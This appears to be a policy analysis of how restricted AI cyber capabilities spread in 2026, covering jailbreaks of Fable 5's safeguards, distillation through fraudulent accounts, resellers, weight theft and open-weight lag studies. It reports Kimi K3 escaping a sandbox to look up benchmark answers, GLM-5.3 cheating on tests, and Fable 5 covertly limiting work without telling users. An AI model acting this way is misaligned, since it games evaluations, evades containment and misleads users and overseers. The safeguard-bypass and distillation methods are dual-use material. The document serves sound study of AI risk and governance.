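Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, can look for flaws in source code, the text that programmers write. It still refuses to look for them in compiled programs, the versions that computers run, because attackers often have only the compiled program, while defenders usually have the source code. Its safeguards first use signals from inside the model to pick out requests related to cybersecurity. A separate language model then helps decide which of those to block. Anthropic reports fewer false alarms than with Fable 5 at launch, but still more than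 with its less powerful Opus 5.

Anthropic charges users for some requests that are blocked before Fable replies. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* says this applies to requests stopped by the classifiers for biology, distillation and frontier AI development. Anthropic charges for these to discourage coordinated attacks on the safeguards, and says these categories have the fewest false alarms. Cybersecurity requests blocked before a reply are free. The classifiers also check files and search results, so a document can cause a block even if the user's own message is harmless.

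The AI development category covers a narrow set of tasks, such as building systems to train a model across many computers. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that, as with suspected distillation, Fable 5 originally limited this work without telling users, and that Anthropic ended the secrecy after developers complained.

The current version, Fable 5.2, dates from 9 November and still has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

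### Was the order justified?

The government's letter did not explain its concern in detail, but there is a reasonable case for acting quickly. Anthropic had written that models of this class posed significant risks, and only the safeguards kept the public from using Fable 5's most dangerous abilities. Within three days, a competent outside team had got past those safeguards. That Friday, officials could not know how much further the technique might go, and they could lift a suspension later if it proved unnecessary.

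Anthropic replied that the technique gave attackers nothing new. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it called the flaws minor and already known, and complained that officials had provided only verbal evidence. The company later reported that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws. Every model it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, could write the same demonstration code. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, also thought Fable 5 posed no greater risk than other available models.

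Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in that conclusion, but anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the comparison on the other models. If the conclusion is right, the shutdown did not deprive attackers of the demonstrated capability. The comparison does not show whether the same technique could have unlocked something worse. The government centre's tests are better evidence on that question and support Anthropic's position, but nobody had those results on 12 June.

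A ban on foreigners also didn't match the danger. A jailbreak works as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one, and Anthropic's foreign employees were not the most likely attackers. Officials may have chosen export controls simply because they already had the power to impose them. A pause of a few days for everyone, with written reasons and a review date, would have been easier to defend than an order that lasted 18 days.

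More broadly, Anthropic objected that every provider's safeguards have narrow weaknesses, so a government that recalled models over them would stop nearly all releases. It wanted governments to block models only under a law with a fair procedure, as Amodei proposed again in November. On the day the controls ended, Anthropic promised officials earlier access to new models and their safeguards, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for government research. It is hard to know how voluntary this cooperation was, as with OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6 Sol that month.

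Anthropic and several Glasswing partners, including Amazon, have since begun developing a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, from 0 to 4. The score depends on how much a jailbreak adds to attackers' existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could discover it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets a zero, whatever its other scores. Amazon's technique would presumably get a zero if Anthropic's comparison is right.

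Such a scale could help officials decide when to intervene, but one party to the June dispute drafted it. A jailbreak's score also depends on what other tools can already do. In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak that uncovered the Log4Shell flaw in December 2021 would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects that flaw. This makes sense for judging the effect of one more jailbreak. However, if several companies' models become equally dangerous together, a weakness in any one of them will score low.

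### The cost to users

Anthropic demonstrated two of the abilities that make up controllability particularly clearly when it withdrew Fable 5 worldwide within hours and changed the model's safeguards in less than three weeks. But a government that can give orders to a hosting company gains much the same power, and one used that power in June before anyone had agreed on what the evidence meant.

Much of the disruption fell on customers. Anthropic had told subscribers that their plans would include Fable 5 at no extra charge from 9 to 22 June, but they got less than four days of this. When the model returned, most plans included it for another week, for up to half of a user's weekly allowance, and after that subscribers had to buy credits. Companies that had built Fable 5 into their products had to find a replacement on a Friday evening. It helped that Opus 4.8 was still available, but businesses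 that had chosen Fable 5 for work that Opus could not do had to wait or go to a competitor. Any company that relies on a hosted model would be wise to test a second one in advance, preferably from a different provider.

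## How a restricted capability reaches others

When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June 2026, several other models could still find the flaws in Amazon's report. Restriction holds a capability back only until people outside the chosen group get a substitute that is good enough for the task, either another model or another route to the same model. Commey judges substitutes one task at a time, because a model that finds flaws in software may still be unable to break into a network by itself.

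Outsiders can get a restricted capability in five main ways. They can train a comparable model from scratch, train a weaker model on the restricted model's answers, use the restricted model through somebody who has access, steal its weights, or wait for another developer to publish an equally good model.

### Independent development and falling costs

A rival that starts from scratch needs chips, data, money and researchers who can run a very large training job. It needs nothing from the first developer, so limits on access to that developer's model cannot stop it. Secrecy about methods can slow it a little. OpenAI described GPT-2's design, data and algorithms in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) observes that secret methods then spread when they leak, when employees change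 companies, or when somebody else has the same idea.

A well-funded rival can develop a similar capability quickly. OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol 80 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and Sol worried White House officials enough that they asked for a staggered launch. This fits Amodei's remark that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, though it doesn't prove that the two models were equally good at hacking.

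Developers with less money have to wait until training gets cheaper. This happens as chips deliver more computing per dollar and as better algorithms need less computing for the same result. Pilz and colleagues write this as p = f_a(f_h(i)), where f_h(i) is the number of computing operations that i dollars buys, and f_a converts those operations into a performance of p. As both functions improve, developers can get better performance for the same money, or the same performance for less.

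The cost of training a model to a given level of performance has fallen steeply. Training a program to classify images with 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later Mosaic reported matching its performance for a tenth of the price. Chips for machine learning doubled their computing per dollar about every two years, while better algorithms halved the computing needed for the ImageNet result every nine months. Together, these trends would cut the cost by a factor of about 13 in two years.

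Most newer figures are for the price of using a model. Anthropic's list price for its strongest cyber model fell by 68 percent between Mythos Preview in April 2026 and Mythos 5.2 in November. According to Commey, AISI estimated in July that one 100-million-token attempt at a cyber range would cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI's estimates compare different models in a single month, so they don't show how fast prices are falling, but they suggest that the price of an attempt will stop few attackers.

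Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of falling costs. Under the access effect, more people can afford a given level of performance. Under the performance effect, everyone's budget, including the leader's, buys more performance. Suppose a dangerous capability costs $1 billion to train today, the cost of any given performance falls tenfold every two years, and budgets stay the same.

| Years from now | Cost of the capability | Who can afford it | What the leader's $1 billion buys, at today's prices |
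|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | The leader | $1 billion of training |
| 2 | $100 million | Also a company with $100 million | $10 billion |
| 4 | $10 million | The same two | $100 billion |
| 6 | $1 million | Also a university group with $1 million | $1 trillion |

The company gets the capability after two years, but by then the leader can train a model that would cost ten times as much to train today. If that model has a new dangerous capability, the leader will again be the first to discover it and decide what to do with it. A leader can therefore keep finding new capabilities to restrict, while each old one eventually becomes cheap enough for almost anyone.

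In practice, the largest developers have also raised their budgets, which widens their lead. A performance ceiling narrows it, because followers catch up on a task once further improvement adds little. This matters for misuse because an attacker only needs a model that is good enough. A model that can reliably break into a hospital's network remains dangerous to that hospital even after the leader builds a better one.

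Pilz and colleagues expect most dangerous capabilities to appear first in large general models, but biology may be an exception. Training AlphaFold took about a thousandth of the computing used to train GPT-3. The cost of training specialised tools of that size may prevent very few people from building them, even at the start.

### Distillation from a hosted model

In the original 2015 form of distillation, the student model learned to match the probabilities its teacher gave to every possible answer. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains that hosted models don't reveal enough information for this, so developers now collect the teacher's written answers and train the student to predict them. The method saves money because the teacher has already done much of the work of finding good answers.

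The receiver needs a reasonably capable model of its own, a large supply of useful questions, and so much access to the teacher model that the provider will probably notice. It also prefers answers that include the teacher's reasoning. Providers try to hide or summarise that reasoning, and they look for large groups of accounts that send similar requests.

Anthropic has published two detailed accounts of campaigns against Claude. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers of generating over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) accused seven Chinese developers of running such campaigns.

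| Developer | Exchanges, February account | Exchanges, September account | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not accused | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
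| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count | |
| SenseTime | Not accused | No count | |

Between the two accounts, Anthropic told US lawmakers that Alibaba had generated 28.8 million exchanges from 22 April to 5 June (Uren, 2026, *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*). That period overlaps with the one in the table, so the two counts can't be added together.

These campaigns can adapt quickly. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Turning the answers into a finished model takes longer, because the developer still has to filter them and train its own model further.

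Anthropic says it has "high confidence" in its attribution of the campaigns, based on evidence such as internet addresses, request data and information from industry partners. Outsiders cannot check most of that evidence, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. In a joint advisory from September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI make similar accusations against DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun, and say the Chinese government probably knew. The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but this could only be true of later versions, because R1 came out in January 2025 and GPT-5 in August.

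DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not replied publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared in February. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment from the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, when *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) reported the accusation in June. The article quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, who called the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Anthropic accused SenseTime three months later.

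China's commerce ministry responded to the US advisory on 9 September. Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that a spokesperson called the allegations groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that US companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms. Distillation is common, and Anthropic agrees that it is a legitimate method. Anthropic objects to the fake accounts and the breach of its terms, which the ministry's general defence of the technique doesn't address.

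### How much distillation explains

The US agencies call distillation "the critical core" of these companies' AI development. Amodei made a more limited claim in a July statement on Anthropic's website, writing that distillation cannot bring China's capabilities level with the US frontier but can bring them within a few months of it.

Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, argues that even distillation's effect on the pace of Chinese progress is overstated. Distilled answers give a model a rough initial ability to reason, but the largest gains come later from reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own attempts at problems that a program can check. Another model's answers are poorly suited to that stage. DeepSeek also trained one early reasoning model without starting from distilled examples, although this was less efficient. If US models became unavailable,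 Chinese developers could pay experts to write examples, as US companies do. Beren works at Zyphra, an AI company that also distils from other models.

Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, takes a similar view. In February he estimated that the exchanges by Moonshot and MiniMax totaled 150 to 400 billion tokens. One of Olmo 3's training sets had 20 billion, so this was enough to improve a model meaningfully. He thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect, but Anthropic has since counted about 80 times as many from DeepSeek in two weeks, so his judgment about DeepSeek was based on a count that is now outdated.

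In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert argues that distillation matters less as developers spend more on reinforcement learning. Distillation helps most when a company enters a field where it has little data of its own, such as advanced physics. The strongest model is often not the best teacher, and some teachers unexpectedly make the student model worse.

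The sharpest disagreement is over Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced on 16 July 2026. The US agencies say Moonshot used significant amounts of data from Fable 5 to train K3. Lambert had written in August that Fable 5 probably came too late to have any effect. Fable 5 was available to the public for about three days in June and 15 days in July before Moonshot's announcement. Moonshot could have used Fable 5's answers in the last stages of training, but they can hardly explain most of K3's abilities.

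Anthropic reports significant gains from distillation in its own experiments, which used fewer exchanges than these companies collected, but it gives no figures. A convincing estimate would require comparing the same model trained with and without the distilled data. The size of the campaigns shows that the companies found Claude's answers valuable. Distillation has probably saved them time and money, but it is much harder to say how many months later their models would have arrived without it.

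Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which only approved customers could use. Zhipu did try to extract Fable 5's cyber skills, but gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. Its staff then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another US company's leading model, which they considered less well protected. Safeguards on one model can therefore lead a distiller to switch to another model instead of stopping.

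Blocking cyber questions may not be enough to keep a restricted capability from reaching other models. Anthropic found that training on a frontier model's general reasoning can help another model gain dangerous abilities in cybersecurity or biology, even when the answers contain little about those subjects. The model trained this way doesn't inherit the frontier model's safeguards.

### Access through intermediaries

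People can use a restricted model without copying it. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, but Uren describes a grey market of resellers who hold accounts abroad and pass on customers' requests. The customers include professors, students and programmers as well as AI companies. Discounts from the official price reach 70 to 90 percent, partly because resellers use free trial credits, split one subscription among many people, and sell records of the conversations to developers for distillation.

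This route works immediately but is unreliable, because the provider may close the account at any time and some resellers secretly substitute a cheaper model. Anthropic says Moonshot did the reverse, sending almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days, so people who thought they were using Kimi got answers from a model that Anthropic doesn't offer in their country.

A provider's classifiers still check requests that come through a reseller, but the provider no longer knows who is making them. One reseller was serving more than a dozen unrelated customers from a single Claude account. One of those customers used Claude to draft a grant application for research at a state-linked laboratory on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The application proposed to weaken a virus, and the classifiers let it through, although the same knowledge could help somebody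 strengthen one. Cases like this led Anthropic to conclude that it can safely offer the most advanced biological capabilities only through programmes for trusted users.

Stolen credentials can also give outsiders access. Anthropic found that a criminal had used one company's stolen API key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Vetting customers makes such access harder to get, but the group that gained access to Mythos Preview on its first day needed only a connection to a contractor.

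### Theft of the weights

A thief who copies the weights gets the whole model at once, and the developer has no more control over that copy than over a published one. Pilz and colleagues think competitors, states and major terrorist groups might attempt this. The thief needs access to the developer's systems or an insider's help, and then enough hardware to run the model.

Developers can make theft harder by limiting which people and machines can read the weights, keeping them encrypted when not in use, and recording every access. Large files also take longer to copy. The weights of Kimi K3 take up about 1.56 terabytes. If a developer limited outgoing traffic from the computers holding them to 10 megabits per second, copying them over that connection would take about two weeks, which gives security staff time to notice. An insider who can carry a storage device out of the building avoids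 that limit, so a developer also has to protect its buildings and check its staff.

There is little public evidence about how often theft succeeds. Stable Diffusion's weights leaked shortly before their planned release in 2022, but that is very different from stealing a frontier model's weights from a guarded data centre. A government that had stolen such a model would have strong reason to keep it secret, so the lack of public cases is only weak reassurance. RAND judges that companies cannot currently protect weights against the most capable state hackers, which suggests that a determined state could succeed. Amodei gave the security of the weights as a main reason for delaying Anthropic's next model.

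### Comparable open-weight models

People need the least effort to obtain a restricted capability when another developer publishes a comparable model. DeepSeek published R1 under a licence that lets people use and modify it freely, along with six smaller models distilled from it. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 eleven days after announcing it. By July 2026, AISI had found that leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

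But a person who can download a model can't necessarily run it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, and a model runs at a useful speed only if its weights fit in the memory of accelerators, the specialised chips that do most of the calculation. An Nvidia H200 accelerator has 141 gigabytes of memory, so K3's weights alone need at least 12 of them. The model also needs memory for the text it is working on. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators with very fast connections between them.

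This recommendation is about efficiency. Hyperstack, a cloud company, relays Moonshot's explanation that K3 runs more efficiently when many chips can exchange data quickly. Moonshot has published no minimum, according to Northflank, another hosting company. A user's report on Hugging Face, *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, describes running the model on two machines with eight chips each, and another user there lists layouts with as few as eight newer chips. Even eight of these chips are beyond the reach of most individuals and small hospitals, but within reach of a government or a large criminal group. Smaller models are much easier to run. The larger version of gpt-oss, which OpenAI published in 2025, fits on one chip with 80 gigabytes of memory.

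People without the hardware can pay a company to run K3 for them. This gives them most of its abilities for the price of the tokens, but it again puts them behind a host that can monitor requests, block them or hand over records to the police. An attacker who wants to avoid this has to buy or rent the chips and keep them running. The amount of hardware needed therefore affects who can use an open-weight model in secret more than who can use it at all.

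### Which routes restriction closes

How much a developer can do about these routes depends partly on how it releases its own model.

| Route | Only staff use the model | Vetted customers use it | The public uses it through a host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent development | Open | Open | Open |
| Distillation | Closed, unless an insider helps | Much narrower | Open until the provider detects it |
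| Intermediaries | Closed, unless an insider helps | Narrower, but customers and contractors can leak access | Open until the provider detects them |
| Theft of weights | Open to a capable attacker | Open to a capable attacker | Open to a capable attacker |
| Comparable open-weight model | Open | Open | Open |

Choosing users carefully does little against theft, because a thief attacks the computers that store the weights and doesn't need an account. It may even give a state that cannot buy access more reason to steal the model. A developer has to improve its security whatever it decides about customers.

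The value of closing one route depends on how fast the others are. Commey's model treats each route as having a constant chance of success over time and adds the rates. Suppose an attacker would need a year on average to get a substitute through distillation, and a year on average to get one from a comparable open-weight release. With both routes open, the average wait is six months, so ending distillation doubles it. If the open-weight release takes only two months on average, ending distillation lengthens the average wait from about 52 days to 61.

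This calculation assumes that the routes are independent, a simplification that Commey acknowledges. Several of the companies that Anthropic accuses of distilling Claude also publish their weights. If distillation helps them release those weights sooner, preventing it would slow both routes and gain more than nine days. If Beren and Lambert are right that distillation now contributes little, the gain would be close to nine days.

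## How long restriction has delayed open-weight equivalents

In most public tests from 2026, the best open-weight models could hack about as well as closed models from four to seven months earlier. New hacking capabilities have therefore been available only through providers' monitored services for roughly that long before anyone could download a model with similar abilities. This estimate is based on simulated attacks and benchmark scores, and it doesn't show how much of the delay comes from restricting access.

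### Measuring a lag

*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the time between its release and the earliest date on which any closed model had reached its score on the same test. For example, Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis in June 2026, 3.4 months after GPT-5.4 had reached that level.

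This lag can be measured only for capabilities that open-weight models have already matched, so it doesn't show how far they are behind the frontier. When GLM-5.2 came out, Fable 5 already scored 60 on the same index, and nobody knew how long open-weight developers would take to reach that score. The lag can also stay the same length while the open-weight models that arrive after it become much more dangerous.

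### AISI's July 2026 study

In July, AISI published its first estimate of how far open-weight models lag in hacking, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, each possibly the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out.

The larger part of the study used 70 narrow tasks, which test single skills such as attacking a website or breaking a cipher. Of these, 18 suited technical people with little security experience, 25 suited apprentices, 19 suited practitioners with three to ten years' experience, and 8 required an expert. Each model had five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI found the same matches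 with its full set of 96 tasks and a limit of 50 million tokens per task.

AISI also ran the models on several cyber ranges, including "The Last Ones", the 32-step company network that Mythos Preview was the first to finish. Each model had ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that had not been at the frontier of hacking ability. The other ranges gave broadly similar results. AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because it has fewer ranges than tasks. It also can't tell whether a stalled model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan.

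Together, these results gave a lag of four to seven months. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months in internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025.

The open-weight models were also cheaper to use:

| What AISI priced | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| One range attempt of 100 million tokens | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: about $85 | GLM-5.2: about $46; V4-Pro: $1.19 |
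| One narrow task, Opus 4.6 against GLM-5.2 | $15.17 | $6.12 |
| One narrow task, Opus 4.5 against V4-Pro | $12.50 | $0.28 |

The prices per task are more informative than the prices per attempt because they cover only tasks that both models solved every time. On those tasks, V4-Pro cost about one forty-fifth as much as Opus 4.5. The price per range attempt overstates V4-Pro's savings, since the model didn't get as far. AISI used the developers' advertised prices but ran the open-weight models through other hosts, so real costs may differ.

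The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) also found that GLM-5.2's hacking ability matched that of Opus 4.6. It rated the model's overall ability as on par with that of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, which implies a lag of about six months in general ability.

All these closed models came out before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen. AISI warned that its July results were not a basis for predicting whether open-weight models would repeat those jumps.

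### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

UK AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together in July, before Moonshot published the weights, and found it well behind the frontier (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). One test, ExploitBench, uses 41 real flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The model is told about a flaw and tries to turn it into an attack, with milestones ranging from crashing the program to running any code it likes on the target, the most serious outcome. Kimi K3 never reached that outcome in the 41 tasks, while the best US models reached it in 20 on average.

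On the 32-step attack "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best US models reached step 28.5. It finished the attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest models. The testers had switched off the US models' safeguards to measure their full ability. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The results are preliminary, partly because Moonshot's hosting setup limited which tests the two institutes could run.

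A wide gap in scores can correspond to a short lag when frontier models improve quickly. Kimi K3's average of 17 steps is close to the 16 that Opus 4.6, a model a little over five months older, averaged in AISI's earlier tests, but frontier scores had jumped in between. The lag also depends on the measure. Kimi K3 completed its first full attack on this range about 100 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, but its average still trailed Preview's 22 steps. The same ten attempts therefore give a lag of just over three months if measured by the first complete attack, and a longer one if measured by average steps.

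Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. It said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, and meanwhile gave access only to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws. That beat Fable 5, which was two months older, although Fable's safeguards may have lowered its score.

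Anthropic now believes that the cyber capability it restricted in April has spread. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, is strong at building complete exploits by itself. If the two models are comparable, the delay was under five months. But Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind the closed frontier. Counting back from August, this would put GLM-5.3 at the frontier's level in early 2026, before Mythos Preview.

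Both can be right, since a model can build working exploits without matching Preview across a whole set of tests. Anthropic also has an interest in drawing attention to a rival's weak safeguards. Its staff got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests using simple techniques that failed against Claude.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5

The clearest comparison with a restricted model came on 8 December. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports on three new ranges with stronger defences than the old ones. Both models used the same agent software and hacking tools, without internet access. AISI turned off Mythos 5's safeguards and used Kimi as Moonshot offers it through its API. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, gives the results:

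| Range | What the model faces | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | Starts inside a small company network with antivirus on every machine | Finished 3 of 10; average step 20 of 23 | Finished 2 of 10; average step 19 of 23 |
| Doing Life Advanced | Starts outside with no login; can reach one vulnerable website | Finished 1 of 10 | Finished none of 10; best attempt reached step 21 of 23 |
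| Zero Energy | A network that security reviewers left with no known way in | Finished none of 12 | Finished none of 12 |

One extra success in ten attempts is too small a difference to show that Kimi is better at hacking, and AISI says it can't rule out modest differences in either direction. The result on the Zero Energy network shows that the frontier has since advanced. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra have both broken into that network.

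Kimi refused none of the tasks, and AISI did not have to jailbreak or modify it. Each successful attack cost about $42. An attacker would also pay for failed attempts. If those cost about the same, each success would cost roughly $140 on Doing Life and $420 on the advanced version. Failures could cost more, because each attempt could use up to 200 million tokens.

Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its app and API on 23 October, 136 days later. It promised the weights by 4 November, which would make the lag to a downloadable model 148 days. AISI concludes that the gap has broadly held since July.

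AISI compared Kimi with Mythos 5, so its comparison does not directly show how long open-weight models took to match Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April. Epoch AI describes Mythos 5 as only a modest improvement on Preview in cyber benchmarks. Open-weight models had therefore probably matched Preview by early November, seven months after its announcement, and perhaps by August if Anthropic is right about GLM-5.3.

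Moonshot could have released a model that was better at hacking. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking* that the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data so that the open release wouldn't push the limits of freely available models. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real flaws, the released version solved 81 percent of tasks, while a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5 percent. Kimi K3 had solved 33.3 percent three months earlier. Part of the remaining lag is therefore due to Moonshot's own choice, which it could reverse in its next release.

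### General ability and biology

Epoch AI's latest estimate is that the best open-weight models trail the best closed models in general ability by an average of four months. The estimate covers January to May 2026 and uses an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day in that period, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. It then averaged the intervals between the two dates.

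The measured lag depends on what counts as a match. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out on 20 April, while the closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 the previous November. By those scores, Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind. But the scores have wide margins of error, so Epoch AI recalculated them many times from random samples of the benchmark results. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the closed model in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. When Epoch AI instead required a strictly higher score, the average lag rose from four months to six.

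Epoch AI gives two reasons why even this may be too short. First, open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers train harder for the public ones. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of eight to ten months on private tests and four to six on public ones. Second, closed developers don't always release their best models, and the index leaves out any model with too few public results. If the index omits restricted models, its lag is a poor measure of what restriction achieves.

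AISI, CAISI and Epoch AI do not appear to have published a comparable lag for biology. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a general lag of four to eight months, based on outside data and models up to October 2025. It also reports that non-experts who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for recovering a virus, compared with those who had only the internet. But it doesn't give the time open-weight models took to become as helpful. AISI could measure this by giving the same exercise to people using open-weight models.

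The cyber figures can't replace the missing figure for biology, and AISI warns against using them to draw conclusions about other capabilities. A developer can train a model on thousands of hacking problems that a program checks within minutes, whereas a laboratory may need weeks to check one biological result. That might make the lag in biology longer, but it might also be shorter because specialised biological models are cheap to train.

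### From test scores to real attacks

AISI's new ranges have antivirus software and stricter login rules, but no defenders who detect and respond to intruders, and no penalty for setting off alarms. Both Doing Life ranges contain a route deliberately built in for the attacker, and none of the three ranges includes cloud services. Two models that look equal under these conditions may differ considerably against a company that actively defends itself. The lag for attacks on well-defended targets could be longer than five months, and Zero Energy is the only one of the three ranges that begins to test this.

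Scores also depend on how hard testers try to draw out a model's abilities. AISI made no special effort with GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro in July and thinks it slightly underestimated them. An attacker with the weights can retrain the model for one kind of attack and has months to work on it. Cheating, however, inflates scores. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that the security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 broke its instructions in some tests. Kimi K3 escaped a sandbox to look up a benchmark's answers online.

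Even an honest score may be a poor measure of practical value. *How far behind are open models?* found that the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. By contrast, they consider GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. R1 surely had some paying users, but the contrast suggests that open-weight models became much more useful without getting closer to the frontier on benchmarks.

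An attacker also doesn't have to wait for a model that equals the frontier. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, describe how GLM-5.3, which was at least six months behind the frontier on Epoch AI's index, attacked six recent releases of the Firefox browser. It worked out flaws from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users, then built attacks that could steal saved passwords from anyone who opened a web page. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing.

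Other attackers will need longer than the measured lag. A person without a rack of accelerators can't run Kimi K3.1 Pro privately on the day its weights appear. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the frontier within a year. That is a better estimate than five months for a lone criminal who wants to avoid all hosting services. Even a group that can afford the hardware has to learn to use the model and find targets.

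### Does restriction cause the lag?

How much delay restriction caused depends on what the developer would have done instead. If Anthropic had published the weights of Mythos 5 on 9 June, there would have been no lag, so keeping them private delayed an open-weight equivalent by almost five months, regardless of why rivals were behind. But Anthropic could also have sold the model to everyone through its API, with safeguards. Compared with that, any delay from choosing customers is much harder to find.

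The July study allows a comparison between public and restricted models. Open-weight models took four to seven months to match Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, which Anthropic sold to the public, and a little under five months to match Mythos 5, which only approved customers could use. If restricting access had slowed rivals much, the lag behind Mythos 5 should have been longer. This is weak evidence, because rivals could still learn from public models of similar strength, such as Fable 5. Similarly, GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released to the public in April, was on par with Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks.

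Rivals may lag because they lack the resources to go faster. Pukar Hamal, who runs SecurityPal AI, said in Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) that China lacks the most advanced chips and the data to build a competitive frontier model. The White House has accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips, which suggests that legal supplies were not enough. If chip supply is the main constraint, export controls on hardware explain more of the lag than any developer's choice of customers.

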